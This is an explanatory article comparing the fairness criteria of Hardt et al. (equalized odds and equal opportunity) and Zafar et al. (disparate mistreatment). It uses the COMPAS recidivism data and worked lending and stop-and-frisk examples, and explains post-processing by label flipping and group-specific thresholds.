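# Equality of Opportunity and Disparate Mistreatment as Fairness Criteria for Classifiers: Hardt et al. (2016) and Zafar et al. (2017) Compared

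## The two criteria and the error rates they compare

Equality of opportunity and disparate mistreatment are fairness criteria for classifiers. A classifier is a rule, usually learned from past data, that sorts cases into two classes, for example by predicting whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a defendant will commit another crime. Every such rule makes mistakes, and its mistakes can affect groups differently. A bank's classifier may turn away creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, even if nobody at the bank intends it and the classifier is equally accurate for both sexes. Both criteria compare error rates between social groups defined by a characteristic such as race or sex, called the sensitive attribute, and a classifier passes when the rates are equal.

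Two research groups arrived at this idea independently and posted their papers online in October 2016. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a strict criterion (equalized odds) and a weaker one (equal opportunity), and showed how to adjust a trained classifier to meet either. They presented the work at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) that December. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, called unequal error rates disparate mistreatment and addressed them while training the classifier. They presented their paper at the World Wide Web conference in April 2017.

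### The COMPAS dispute

Error rates of this kind had become a public issue five months before the two papers. In May 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) published *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the American news organization ProPublica into COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of committing another crime. Courts in several states used such scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and supervision. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, derives the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions. Yet among people who committed no further crime, COMPAS had marked Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones.

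A companion article, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives the method and the raw counts. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people whom officials in Broward County, Florida, had screened in 2013 and 2014, kept the ones screened before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. Anyone who faced charges for a new offense within two years counted as a recidivist, that is, a reoffender. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labeled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated every score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. For the Black and white defendants with a two-year record, the counts were these:

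| | Scored low | Scored medium or high |
|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 |

A table like this, which crosses predictions with outcomes, is called a confusion table, and it contains all the information in the dispute. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 (45 percent) were labeled higher risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 percent). The opposite error was more common for white defendants, with 48 percent of white reoffenders receiving a low score, compared with 28 percent of Black reoffenders.

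Northpointe rejected the analysis, and so did some outside researchers. In September 2016 Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had not shown any racial bias in COMPAS. They reanalyzed 5,278 of the cases and found that a given risk level corresponded to roughly the same rearrest rate for both races. Police rearrested 29 percent of low-risk white defendants and 35 percent of low-risk Black defendants; the figures were 53 and 56 percent at medium risk, and 73 and 75 percent at high risk. Overall, 39 percent of white and 52 percent of Black defendants were rearrested. They wrote that this overall difference is a fact about the defendants and the justice system, and can't be used to judge whether the instrument is biased.

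They also objected that ProPublica had reduced a three-level score to a yes-or-no prediction, and that it had tested the scale on pretrial defendants when Northpointe had developed it for people on probation or parole. The first objection does little to weaken ProPublica's finding, because the disparity grew when ProPublica repeated the count with only high scores treated as a prediction of crime. Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to receive a false high-risk rating. The second is a fair point about how the tool should be used, but Broward County did use it on pretrial defendants.

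Both sides had their arithmetic more or less right, but one tested for equal error rates and the other for calibration. When the groups reoffend at different rates, a score cannot in general pass both tests.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's two-year file also contains too many reoffenders, because the reporters applied the two-year cutoff properly only to people who had not reoffended. The file therefore shows a recidivism rate of 45.1 percent instead of the correct 36.2 percent. This error hardly changes the headline numbers. The 45 and 23 percent are shares of the people who did not reoffend, so the surplus reoffenders do not affect them. The 48 and 28 percent are shares of reoffenders, and they stay the same as long as the surplus reoffenders have scores like the rest. The error does change the proportion of people rated higher-risk who went on to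 reoffend.

### Error rates, scores and thresholds

As a smaller example, suppose a lender has 30 applicants, 15 from a blue group and 15 from a green group, and a model gives each applicant a score from 1 to 4. Suppose we also know who would repay.

| Score | Blue, would repay | Blue, would default | Green, would repay | Green, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
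| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Repayment is the positive outcome. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive. It is 67 percent in the blue group (10 of 15) and 33 percent in the green group (5 of 15). The lender picks a threshold, say 3, and lends to everyone who scores at or above it.

Of the ten blue applicants who would repay, eight get a loan, so the true positive rate (TPR) is 80 percent. The other two are false negatives, so the false negative rate (FNR) is 20 percent. The two rates always add up to 100 percent. Of the five blue applicants who would default, one gets a loan, so the false positive rate (FPR) is 20 percent. In the green group, the TPR is 40 percent, the FNR is 60 percent and the FPR is 10 percent. A green applicant who would repay is half as likely to get a loan as a blue applicant who would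 repay, even though the lender applied the same threshold to both groups.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. If the lender accepts scores of 2 and up, the blue group's TPR rises to 90 percent and its FPR to 60 percent, while the green group's become 80 and 40 percent. If the lender accepts only a score of 4, no defaulter in either group gets a loan, but only 50 percent of blue repayers and 20 percent of green repayers do. Each group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve joins the points for its different thresholds, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis.

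A curve close to the upper left corner means the score separates repayers from defaulters well. The usual summary of the curve is the area under it, which *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case outscores a randomly chosen negative one. Counting ties as half, the area is 0.85 for the blue applicants and 0.75 for the green ones, so the model is worse at separating repayers from defaulters among green applicants. Much of the argument for equal error rates is about who should bear the consequences when a model performs worse on one group.

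### Older ideas of fairness

Hardt and colleagues dismiss the obvious approach to fairness, leaving out the sensitive attribute, as ineffective because other features usually encode it. COMPAS left the attribute out, and so did the lender above, whose threshold ignored color. Each of the other features may reveal almost nothing by itself. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which correlated slightly with being female. Nobody could reliably guess a person's sex from those visits alone, but a full browsing history contains many such features, and together they allow quite accurate guesses. If developers delete a sensitive attribute that a model has been relying on, retraining can recover much the same model from the substitutes.

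Demographic parity looks at outcomes instead. It holds when the classifier gives the positive decision to the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Here A is the sensitive attribute, Ŷ is the classifier's decision, and the bar means "given that". Zafar and colleagues call a violation of this condition disparate impact, a term from American discrimination law. At a threshold of 3 the lender approves 60 percent of blue applicants and 20 percent of green ones, which is well short of parity.

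Hardt and colleagues have two objections to demographic parity. It is too weak because it puts no condition on who gets the positive decisions within a group. A lender could choose blue borrowers carefully and green ones by lottery and still satisfy it. This can happen without malice if the lender has little data on green applicants. Parity is also too strong because it can forbid a perfect classifier. A lender who could foresee every repayment and lent only to people who would repay would approve 67 percent of the blue group and 33 percent of the green, which violates parity. To raise green approvals to the current blue rate of 60 percent, the lender would have to approve nine green applicants when only five would repay, so at least four of the loans would go bad. It is hard to see the lender with perfect foresight as unfair, unless one thinks the repayment rates themselves are the injustice,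 which is a different and larger complaint.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) are more accommodating towards demographic parity in their later journal version, *Fairness Constraints*, where they tie the choice of criterion to the quality of the labels. When past decisions came from biased people and nobody can check whether they were right, as is often the case in hiring, demographic parity has the advantage of not requiring knowledge of who was truly qualified. When the truth is available, they consider parity misleading, because it cannot distinguish differences that qualifications explain from those they don't, and enforcing it can mean rejecting qualified candidates. Error rates can be calculated only when the truth is known, which is a real restriction. ProPublica's "reoffended", for example, actually means "faced new charges", which depends on the police and prosecutors as well as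 on the defendant.

The third older idea is disparate treatment, again a term from the law. A classifier is free of it when two people who are alike in everything except the sensitive attribute always get the same decision. In the notation of Zafar and colleagues, where x stands for a person's other features, z for the sensitive attribute and ŷ for the decision:

P(ŷ | x, z) = P(ŷ | x)

Once you know x, learning the sensitive attribute z tells you nothing more about the decision. A classifier that never sees z satisfies this automatically, so the requirement again amounts to ignoring the sensitive attribute. It covers only explicit use. A decision maker who wants to discriminate can deliberately use a stand-in such as neighborhood, which American law also treats as disparate treatment, but Zafar and colleagues set that case aside as hard to detect. Hardt and colleagues think ignoring the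 attribute achieves too little and are willing to drop the requirement, while Zafar and colleagues want to keep it and add equal error rates.

Comparing people who would in fact succeed is a much older proposal than either paper lets on. In the early 1970s Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, a report for the American College Testing Program, set out six definitions of fair selection for jobs and college places. One of them was her own, and she named it the equal opportunity model. People who could perform satisfactorily if selected should have the same probability of selection whichever group they belong to:

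Pr₁{X > X₁ | Y > Yₚ} = Pr₂{X > X₂ | Y > Yₚ}

X is the test score, X₁ and X₂ are the two groups' cutoffs, Y is later performance, and Yₚ is the pass mark. Replacing "Y > Yₚ" with "would repay" and "X > X₁" with "gets the loan" gives the 2016 equal opportunity criterion, including the separate cutoffs. Neither of the 2016 papers cites her.

Cole also identified a flaw in the leading alternative of her day, which was to admit the applicants with the highest predicted performance. If the test predicts poorly for one group, members of that group need higher scores to reach the same prediction, so the test's weakness hurts the applicants. Hardt and colleagues make the same argument in terms of incentives. Requiring equal error rates shifts the burden of poor prediction from the badly predicted group to the decision maker, who, unlike the applicants, can improve the predictions by collecting better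 data.

### The formal definitions

Let Y be the true outcome, 1 or 0, with 1 as the favorable one. A classifier satisfies equalized odds, in the definition of Hardt and colleagues, when

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both y = 0 and y = 1.

With y = 1 this is equality of TPRs, and with y = 0 equality of FPRs. An equivalent statement is that Ŷ and A are independent given Y: the decision may go along with group membership only as far as the true outcome does. Equal opportunity keeps the y = 1 half and drops the other:

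P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

A perfect classifier meets both conditions whatever the base rates, since its TPR is 1 and its FPR is 0 in every group. This answers the second objection to demographic parity. The definitions also apply to scores. A score satisfies equalized odds when every threshold puts all groups at the same point in the ROC plot, so any cutoff yields a classifier that satisfies equalized odds too.

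The lender can satisfy equal opportunity by keeping the threshold at 3 for blue applicants and lowering it to 2 for green ones. Then 80 percent of repayers in each group get a loan. Equalized odds still fails, because 20 percent of blue defaulters and 40 percent of green defaulters get a loan. Demographic parity also fails, though by less than before, because the approval rate is 60 percent for blue applicants and 53 percent for green ones.

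Zafar and colleagues start from errors in general. They write the true label as y, with values 1 and −1, and the prediction as ŷ, and say that a classifier is free of disparate mistreatment when its misclassification rate is the same for z = 0 and z = 1. Because there are several reasonable ways to measure misclassification, they list five conditions:

- overall misclassification rate: P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 0) = P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 1)
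- false positive rate: P(ŷ ≠ y | y = −1, z = 0) = P(ŷ ≠ y | y = −1, z = 1)
- false negative rate: P(ŷ ≠ y | y = 1, z = 0) = P(ŷ ≠ y | y = 1, z = 1)
- false omission rate: P(ŷ ≠ y | ŷ = −1, z = 0) = P(ŷ ≠ y | ŷ = −1, z = 1)
- false discovery rate: P(ŷ ≠ y | ŷ = 1, z = 0) = P(ŷ ≠ y | ŷ = 1, z = 1)

The FPR and FNR measure how often the classifier is wrong among people with a given true outcome. The false discovery and false omission rates measure how often it is wrong among people with a given prediction. The false discovery rate is the share of people with a positive prediction who are really negative, and the false omission rate is the share of people with a negative prediction who are really positive. Zafar and colleagues recommend these two rates where acting on a positive prediction is expensive, as with some medical treatments.

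It matters a great deal which of the five one picks. Here they all are for COMPAS, from ProPublica's counts, with "will reoffend" as the positive prediction:

| Rate | Share of whom | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misclassification | everyone | 36.2% | 33.0% |
| False positive | those who did not reoffend | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative | those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
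| False discovery | those scored medium or high | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| False omission | those scored low | 35.0% | 28.8% |

COMPAS's overall error rate is nearly the same for Black and white defendants. Its false discovery rate is, if anything, slightly worse for white defendants, since a higher-risk label was wrong about them a little more often. The surplus of reoffenders in the file distorts these rates more than it distorts the FPR and FNR. Only the FPR and FNR show gaps of about 20 percentage points. Much of the dispute between ProPublica and its critics was about which of the rates in this table to use.

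Equalized odds is equivalent to no disparate mistreatment on FPR and FNR together, and equal opportunity is equivalent to no disparate mistreatment on FNR. If the true label is −1, a prediction is wrong exactly when it is 1, so P(ŷ ≠ y | y = −1, z) equals P(ŷ = 1 | y = −1, z). With −1 renamed as 0 and z as A, requiring this probability to be equal across groups is equalized odds for y = 0. If the true label is 1, a wrong prediction is a prediction of −1, so the FNR is one minus the TPR. Two groups therefore have equal FNRs exactly when they have equal TPRs, which is equalized odds for y = 1.

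Satisfying equalized odds does not guarantee the remaining three conditions. Suppose a court had a tool with an FPR of 30 percent and a TPR of 60 percent for both races, and suppose 51 percent of Black and 39 percent of white defendants reoffend, as in ProPublica's file. The tool satisfies equalized odds, but its false discovery rate would be about 32 percent for Black defendants and 44 percent for white defendants, because a larger share of white defendants do not reoffend and can be wrongly flagged.

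### Which outcome counts as positive

The match between equal opportunity and the FNR depends on what Y = 1 stands for. Hardt et al. use it for the outcome that earns the favorable decision, such as repaying a loan. A false negative is then an applicant who would repay but is turned away, and equal opportunity requires that applicants who would repay be equally likely to be turned away in every group.

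Recidivism data usually reverse this convention and code "reoffends" as positive, as Zafar and colleagues do. A false negative is then a reoffender with a low score. Equal FNRs would mean that the same share of reoffenders in each group receives a low score, which may be worth having but is not equality of opportunity. The people with a claim to the favorable decision are those who will not reoffend, and the error that hurts them is the false positive. For COMPAS, then, equal opportunity in the sense that Hardt and colleagues intended means equal FPRs, and ProPublica's figures of 45 and 23 percent clearly violate it.

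Swapping the positive and negative labels exchanges the FPR with the FNR and the false discovery rate with the false omission rate. Equalized odds and the overall misclassification rate do not change. Interpreting a small FNR gap in published results therefore requires knowing which class is labeled positive. Researchers also use the names of these criteria loosely. Zafar et al. give "equality of opportunity" and "predictive equality" as other names for freedom from disparate mistreatment, although the first usually means equal TPRs and the second equal FPRs.

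### Six pedestrians

Zafar and colleagues use a made-up example to show how the new idea differs from the older ones. The example is about stop-and-frisk, the practice in which American police stop pedestrians and search them for weapons. Gender is the sensitive attribute. The officer can see whether a person has a suspicious bulge in their clothing and whether they are close to a crime scene. Three fictitious classifiers, C1, C2 and C3, decide whom to stop.

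| Person | Bulge | Near crime scene | Armed | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | stop | stop |
| Male 2 | yes | no | yes | stop | stop | let go |
| Male 3 | no | yes | no | stop | let go | stop |
| Female 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | let go | stop |
| Female 2 | yes | no | no | stop | stop | stop |
| Female 3 | no | no | yes | let go | stop | let go |

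Comparing Male 1 with Female 1 and Male 2 with Female 2 can reveal disparate treatment, because the two people in each pair have the same recorded features except for gender.

C1 stops all four of those people, so it involves no disparate treatment. It stops every man but only two of the three women, which is disparate impact. It catches both armed men but only one of the two armed women, so its FNRs are 0 percent for men and 50 percent for women, which is disparate mistreatment. Its FPRs are both 100 percent, because it stops the one unarmed man and the one unarmed woman. If being left alone is the favorable outcome, C1 satisfies equal opportunity as Hardt et al. define it, because unarmed men and women are equally certain to be stopped.

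C2 stops two men and two women, so it has no disparate impact. But it stops Male 1 and lets Female 1 go, which is disparate treatment. It classifies all three men correctly but misclassifies two of the three women. Its FNR is 0 percent for men and 50 percent for women, and its FPR is 0 percent for men and 100 percent for women. C2 achieves parity of outcomes even though it works for one gender and fails for the other, which is the first objection that Hardt and colleagues raised to such parity.

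C3 also stops two men and two women. Both genders have an FNR of 50 percent and an FPR of 100 percent, so there is no disparate mistreatment. C3 fails only on disparate treatment, because it treats Male 2 and Female 2 differently. Its error rates are equal across genders but high. It gets four of the six decisions wrong, the most of the three classifiers, compared with three for C1 and two for C2.

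None of the three classifiers passes every test, but the rule "stop anyone who has a bulge and is near a crime scene" does. It ignores gender and stops only Male 1 and Female 1, a third of each group. It has an FPR of 0 and an FNR of 50 percent for both groups, with only two mistakes in total. Its false discovery and false omission rates are also equal across the groups. Such a rule is possible partly because both groups in the example have the same base rate, two armed people out of three. In Broward County, the base rates differ between groups.

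### Where the two papers differ

Although the two criteria are mathematically the same, the field developed two lines of work, mainly because the papers differ on disparate treatment. The definitions of Hardt and colleagues allow a classifier to use the sensitive attribute, and their adjustment method requires it. Zafar and colleagues want a classifier that has equal error rates and is also group-blind, meaning that it does not use the attribute when making decisions. They point to situations where the attribute is unavailable for privacy reasons or where the law forbids its use.

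This extra requirement can reduce accuracy, as the example of the six pedestrians shows. A perfectly accurate classifier would stop Male 2, who is armed, and let Female 2, who is unarmed, go. Their features are identical except for gender, so no rule that ignores gender can classify both correctly.

The papers also differ in how much of their own definition they can deliver. Equalized odds and equal opportunity are the whole of what Hardt and colleagues define, and their method covers both. Zafar and colleagues define five conditions, and their training method does not reach the false discovery and false omission rates; they leave those to future work because of the computational difficulty. In practice they concentrate on the FPR and the FNR, and they treat unfairness as a matter of degree, with an FPR gap and an FNR gap:

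D_FPR = P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 0, y = −1) − P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 1, y = −1)

D_FNR = P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 0, y = 1) − P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 1, y = 1)

The ideal gap is zero, and a positive gap means group 0 has the higher rate. With Black defendants as group 0, COMPAS has a false positive rate gap of 0.21 and a false negative rate gap of −0.20, based on ProPublica's counts.

In practice, the two approaches differ in whether the loan officer must know an applicant's group. With a threshold of 3 for blue applicants and 2 for green ones, the officer cannot decide on an applicant who scores 2 without knowing the applicant's group. The kind of classifier Zafar and colleagues want would use the colors of past borrowers during training, but the officer would not need to know a new applicant's color.

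## How Hardt et al. adjust a finished classifier

Hardt et al. adjust the output of a classifier that has already been trained, without retraining it. In a simple version of their method, a loan officer reads an applicant's score and applies the threshold for the applicant's color. Separate thresholds can equalize one error rate but usually not two at once, and some classifiers output only yes or no, which leaves no threshold to move. In both situations, the method makes some decisions partly at random.

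### Derived predictors

Let R be the model's output, either a yes-or-no label or a score, and let A be the group. A new classifier Ỹ is a derived predictor if it depends on R and A alone, apart from a possible coin toss. Once you know R and A, the person's other features X tell you nothing more about the decision:

P(Ỹ = 1 | R, A, X) = P(Ỹ = 1 | R, A)

Two blue applicants with a score of 3 therefore have the same chance of a loan. If one has a steadier job and the score doesn't reflect that, the derived predictor can't reflect it either.

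Setting up such a predictor requires the model's output, the person's group and the true outcome for a set of past cases. Each later decision requires only the output and the group. Neither stage requires the features or the original training data, and the set-up can use totals instead of individual records. A yes-or-no model and two groups give eight totals, which form one confusion table per group, like ProPublica's table for COMPAS. Broward County could in principle have used such tables to adjust the COMPAS labels without Northpointe's help. The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) calls the method very widely applicable for this reason. Hardt and colleagues add that working from totals makes it easier to protect the privacy of the people in the data.

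The adjustment needs accurate totals. Hardt and colleagues treat the probabilities as known and ignore sampling error, which is reasonable with thousands of cases per group but less so for a small minority. The recorded group can also be wrong, for example when someone guesses people's race from their surnames. In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) studied the case where the set-up data contain such mistakes but the decision maker later knows each person's true group, as an employer often does. They proved that the adjustment still never widens the FPR gap or the TPR gap if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same true group and outcome, the mistakes must be unrelated to the model's predictions. Second, for each outcome, the shares of wrongly recorded people in the two groups must add up to no more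 than 100 percent, a generous limit. If either condition fails, the adjustment can widen the gaps.

### Flipping yes-or-no labels

If the model outputs only labels, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, a derived predictor has four adjustable probabilities, two for each group. For group a, kₐ is the probability of keeping a positive label and fₐ is the probability of flipping a negative label to positive. The decision maker draws each person's final label at random, using the probability for that person's group and original label.

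The new error rates follow directly. Truly negative people end up with a positive decision in one of two ways: the model wrongly labeled them positive and the coin kept the label, or the model labeled them negative and the coin flipped it. The same reasoning applies to truly positive people. Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic fairness*, a set of lecture notes, derives both formulas:

new FPRₐ = kₐ · FPRₐ + fₐ · (1 − FPRₐ)

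new TPRₐ = kₐ · TPRₐ + fₐ · (1 − TPRₐ)

In the ROC plot, the four extreme settings give these points:

- k = 0, f = 0 makes everyone negative and gives (0, 0).
- k = 1, f = 0 leaves the model as it was and gives (FPR, TPR).
- k = 0, f = 1 reverses every label and gives (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR).
- k = 1, f = 1 makes everyone positive and gives (1, 1).

All other settings produce points in the quadrilateral with these four corners, and every point in it can be produced. Chen shows that each point corresponds to exactly one pair of settings unless the group's FPR and TPR are equal. In that case, the labels carry no information about the outcome, and the quadrilateral collapses into the diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

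Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the point must lie where the two quadrilaterals overlap. The diagonal is always part of the overlap, but a classifier on the diagonal is no better than a lottery. *Attainability and Optimality*, a paper on the limits of equalized odds, contains a proof that the overlap also includes better points, under mild assumptions, whenever the original labels are informative (*Attainability and Optimality* (2022)). Equal opportunity asks for less. The two groups may be at different points as long as these are on the same horizontal line, meaning that the TPRs agree. (The conference version by Hardt and colleagues has a slip here and asks for agreement in the first coordinate, which is the FPR.)

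Among the settings that satisfy the fairness condition, the method picks the ones with the lowest expected cost. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, that means the fewest mistakes. Awasthi and colleagues write out the problem in full. In the notation used here, with Ŷ for the model's original label, the task is to choose k₀, f₀, k₁ and f₁ between 0 and 1 so as to minimize the sum, over both groups, of

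[P(Y = 0, A = a, Ŷ = 1) − P(Y = 1, A = a, Ŷ = 1)] · kₐ + [P(Y = 0, A = a, Ŷ = 0) − P(Y = 1, A = a, Ŷ = 0)] · fₐ

subject to

k₀ · FPR₀ + f₀ · (1 − FPR₀) = k₁ · FPR₁ + f₁ · (1 − FPR₁)

k₀ · TPR₀ + f₀ · (1 − TPR₀) = k₁ · TPR₁ + f₁ · (1 − TPR₁)

Each bracket is the share of mistakes that positive decisions would create minus the share they would avoid. Adding P(Y = 1), the error rate of a classifier that rejects everyone, to the sum gives the new classifier's error rate. The objective and constraints are linear in the four settings, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves almost instantly at this size. The program for equal opportunity omits the FPR constraint.

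### A worked example

Take two groups of equal size, with half of each group truly positive. The model has an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of 0.80 in group 0, and an FPR of 0.30 and a TPR of 0.70 in group 1. It is right about 85 percent of group 0 and 70 percent of group 1, or 77.5 percent overall. With these numbers the error rate to minimize is

0.5 − 0.175k₀ + 0.175f₀ − 0.1k₁ + 0.1f₁

which is 0.225 for the unadjusted model, where both k's are 1 and both f's are 0.

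Group 1's quadrilateral lies entirely inside group 0's. Coin tosses can make the good predictions for group 0 as bad as those for group 1, but no coin toss can make the predictions for group 1 as good as those for group 0. The best point in the overlap is the one where group 1 already is, so group 0 has to move there:

0.10k₀ + 0.90f₀ = 0.30

0.80k₀ + 0.20f₀ = 0.70

The solution is k₀ ≈ 0.814 and f₀ ≈ 0.243. The adjusted classifier keeps about 81.4 percent of group 0's positive labels and changes about 24.3 percent of its negative labels to positive.

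Suppose group 0 has 1,000 members, and the model labeled 450 of them positive, 400 correctly and 50 wrongly. The coin now changes about 84 of these labels to negative, including about 74 that were correct. It also changes about 134 negative labels to positive, including about 109 that were correct. The number of mistakes in the group doubles from 150 to 300.

Equal opportunity is much cheaper. Group 0's TPR only has to fall from 0.80 to 0.70, and canceling one in eight of its positive labels (k₀ = 0.875, f₀ = 0) achieves that. Its FPR falls slightly too. The results are these:

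| | Group 0: FPR, TPR | Group 1: FPR, TPR | Accuracy, group 0 | Accuracy, group 1 | Accuracy, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.70 | 85% | 70% | 77.5% |
| Equalized odds | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.70 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.0875, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.70 | 80.6% | 70% | 75.3% |

Group 1's results do not change in either case. The method closes the gap only by making the predictions for group 0 worse, which philosophers call leveling down.

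For equal opportunity, different error costs would reverse this result. The lender could instead raise group 1's TPR to 0.80 by changing a third of its negative predictions to positive. Group 1's FPR would then rise to 0.53, and overall accuracy would be 74.2 percent, only about one point lower than with the other solution. The linear program doesn't produce this solution because its objective is to minimize the number of mistakes. If turning away a good applicant cost more than about 1.23 times as much as accepting a bad one, the optimal solution would leave group 0's predictions unchanged and raise group 1's TPR. Whoever sets the costs therefore also decides, perhaps without realizing it, which group's predictions change.

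With other numbers, the adjustment changes both groups' predictions. Suppose group 0 has an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of 0.60, while group 1 has 0.30 and 0.80. The model is right about 75 percent of each group, but it is too strict with group 0 and too lenient with group 1, and neither quadrilateral contains the other. The best common point is where their upper edges cross, at an FPR of 0.25 and a TPR of 0.67. To reach it, the adjustment changes a sixth of group 0's negative predictions to positive and a sixth of group 1's positive predictions to negative. Accuracy falls to about 71 percent in both groups.

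The best settings aren't always unique. Awasthi and colleagues point out that when half of all people are truly positive, adding the same amount to all four settings doesn't change the error rate or break the fairness condition, as long as every setting stays between 0 and 1. In the main example, k₁ is 1 and f₁ is 0, so the settings can't all be raised or lowered together. In other cases, two engineers could solve the same program correctly and get classifiers that treat people differently.

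### Thresholds for scores

A score contains more information than a label, and throwing it away before the adjustment wastes accuracy. When a score is available, Hardt and colleagues therefore work with each group's whole ROC curve. The lender with 30 applicants has these points to choose from:

| Threshold | Blue: FPR, TPR | Green: FPR, TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 0.50 | 0, 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.10, 0.40 |
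| 2 | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.40, 0.80 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

With one fixed threshold per group, the lender can satisfy equalized odds only where the two curves meet. Here they meet only at the corners, where the lender accepts nobody or everybody. Other curves may cross in between, but the crossing may be a poor operating point.

Randomizing between thresholds gives the lender more choice. If the lender tosses a fair coin for each blue applicant and applies a threshold of 3 or 2 accordingly, the blue group's rates are halfway between the two points, at (0.40, 0.85). Biasing the coin moves the rates along the line between those points. By mixing thresholds, the lender can achieve any pair of rates in the convex hull of a group's ROC curve, which is the smallest region without dents that contains the curve. The hull contains the rates achievable from scores, just as the quadrilateral contains those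 achievable from labels. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention* (2025) still relies on this construction.

Any point that lies in every group's hull can satisfy equalized odds. The upper edge of this shared region follows whichever group's curve is lowest at each FPR, so the worst-predicted group sets the limit for everyone. Along that edge, the best point is the one that minimizes

P(Y = 0) · c_FP · FPR + P(Y = 1) · c_FN · (1 − TPR)

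where c_FP and c_FN are the costs of a false positive and a false negative. Hardt and colleagues print this formula without the two shares P(Y = 0) and P(Y = 1), which is harmless only if the shares are equal or the costs already include them.

The green curve is below the blue one everywhere between the corners, so the lender has to choose a point that green applicants can reach. If both mistakes cost the same, the best point is (0.40, 0.80), which the green group reaches at a threshold of 2. Equalized odds requires the blue group to match it. At a threshold of 3, the blue group already has a TPR of 0.80 but an FPR of only 0.20, so the lender has to double that FPR by lending to more blue defaulters.

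If scores vary continuously, two thresholds are enough to reach any point in a hull. People above the upper threshold always get a positive decision, people below the lower one never do, and those in between get a random decision. Several pairs of thresholds may reach the same point. In their study of credit scores, Hardt and colleagues chose the pair that left the fewest people to a random decision.

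With only four possible scores, no pair of thresholds gives the blue group exactly (0.40, 0.80). Fairlearn, an open-source software library that includes the method, handles such cases by sometimes ignoring the score. For the blue group, it would use a fair coin to choose between thresholds 3 and 2 in eight cases out of nine, and in the ninth it would ignore the score and lend with a probability of 40 percent. The lender would make 21 correct decisions out of 30 on average, compared with 23 when both groups face a threshold of 3.

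This method gives the right error rates, but it can randomize predictions for far more people than choosing at random between two nearby thresholds would. In the library's demonstration, which predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital and equalizes the odds across racial groups, the classifier ignores the score for 44.5 percent of Asian patients and gives each of them a positive prediction with 51 percent probability. Asian patients' scores were the most informative, so the adjustment had to discard the most information for them. With two thresholds, a patient with a very high score would at least be sure of a positive prediction.

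Equal opportunity avoids most of this because it only requires equal TPRs, so each group can stay on its own curve with one fixed threshold. The lender's thresholds of 3 for blue and 2 for green applicants already equalize the TPRs, with 22 correct decisions out of 30. The argument assumes that the curves are continuous and have no dents. Real data sets are finite, so their curves rise in steps, and an exact match may still require a little mixing. When Fairlearn equalizes the TPRs of men and women in the same hospital data, it uses a threshold of 0.104 for nearly all men, but for women it uses 0.110 in about 63 percent of cases and 0.096 in the rest.

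A search over the groups' shared TPR can find the best thresholds for equal opportunity. For each candidate TPR, it reads each group's FPR off its curve and adds up the losses. On a concave curve, each equal increase in the TPR raises the FPR by at least as much as the one before, so the total loss has a single minimum. Hardt and colleagues find it by ternary search, which calculates the loss a third and two thirds of the way along the range. If the loss is lower at the left point, the minimum can't be in the right-hand third, so the search drops that third; otherwise it drops the left-hand third. It then repeats this on the remaining range. After 20 rounds, a range of length 1 has shrunk to about 0.0003. The same search works for equalized odds along the edge of the shared region. Fairlearn tries every threshold instead, since a data set with m different scores allows only m + 1 distinct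 thresholds.

### Who pays for poor predictions

The adjustment makes a classifier less accurate, and Hardt and colleagues see this as partly good because the loss falls on the decision maker. Hardt (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of a lender that has little data about one group. The lender's model flags too many of the group's members as likely to default, and without a fairness rule those people are denied loans. The rule makes these mistakes reduce the lender's profit instead, which gives the lender an incentive to make fewer of them.

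Hardt and colleagues expect the incentive to be much stronger under equalized odds than under equal opportunity, because the loss from predicting a small group badly no longer shrinks with the group's size. The worked example shows how large the difference can be if the starting error rates are the same as before, but group 1 makes up only 10 percent of the population and the lender could improve the model until it predicted group 1 as well as group 0.

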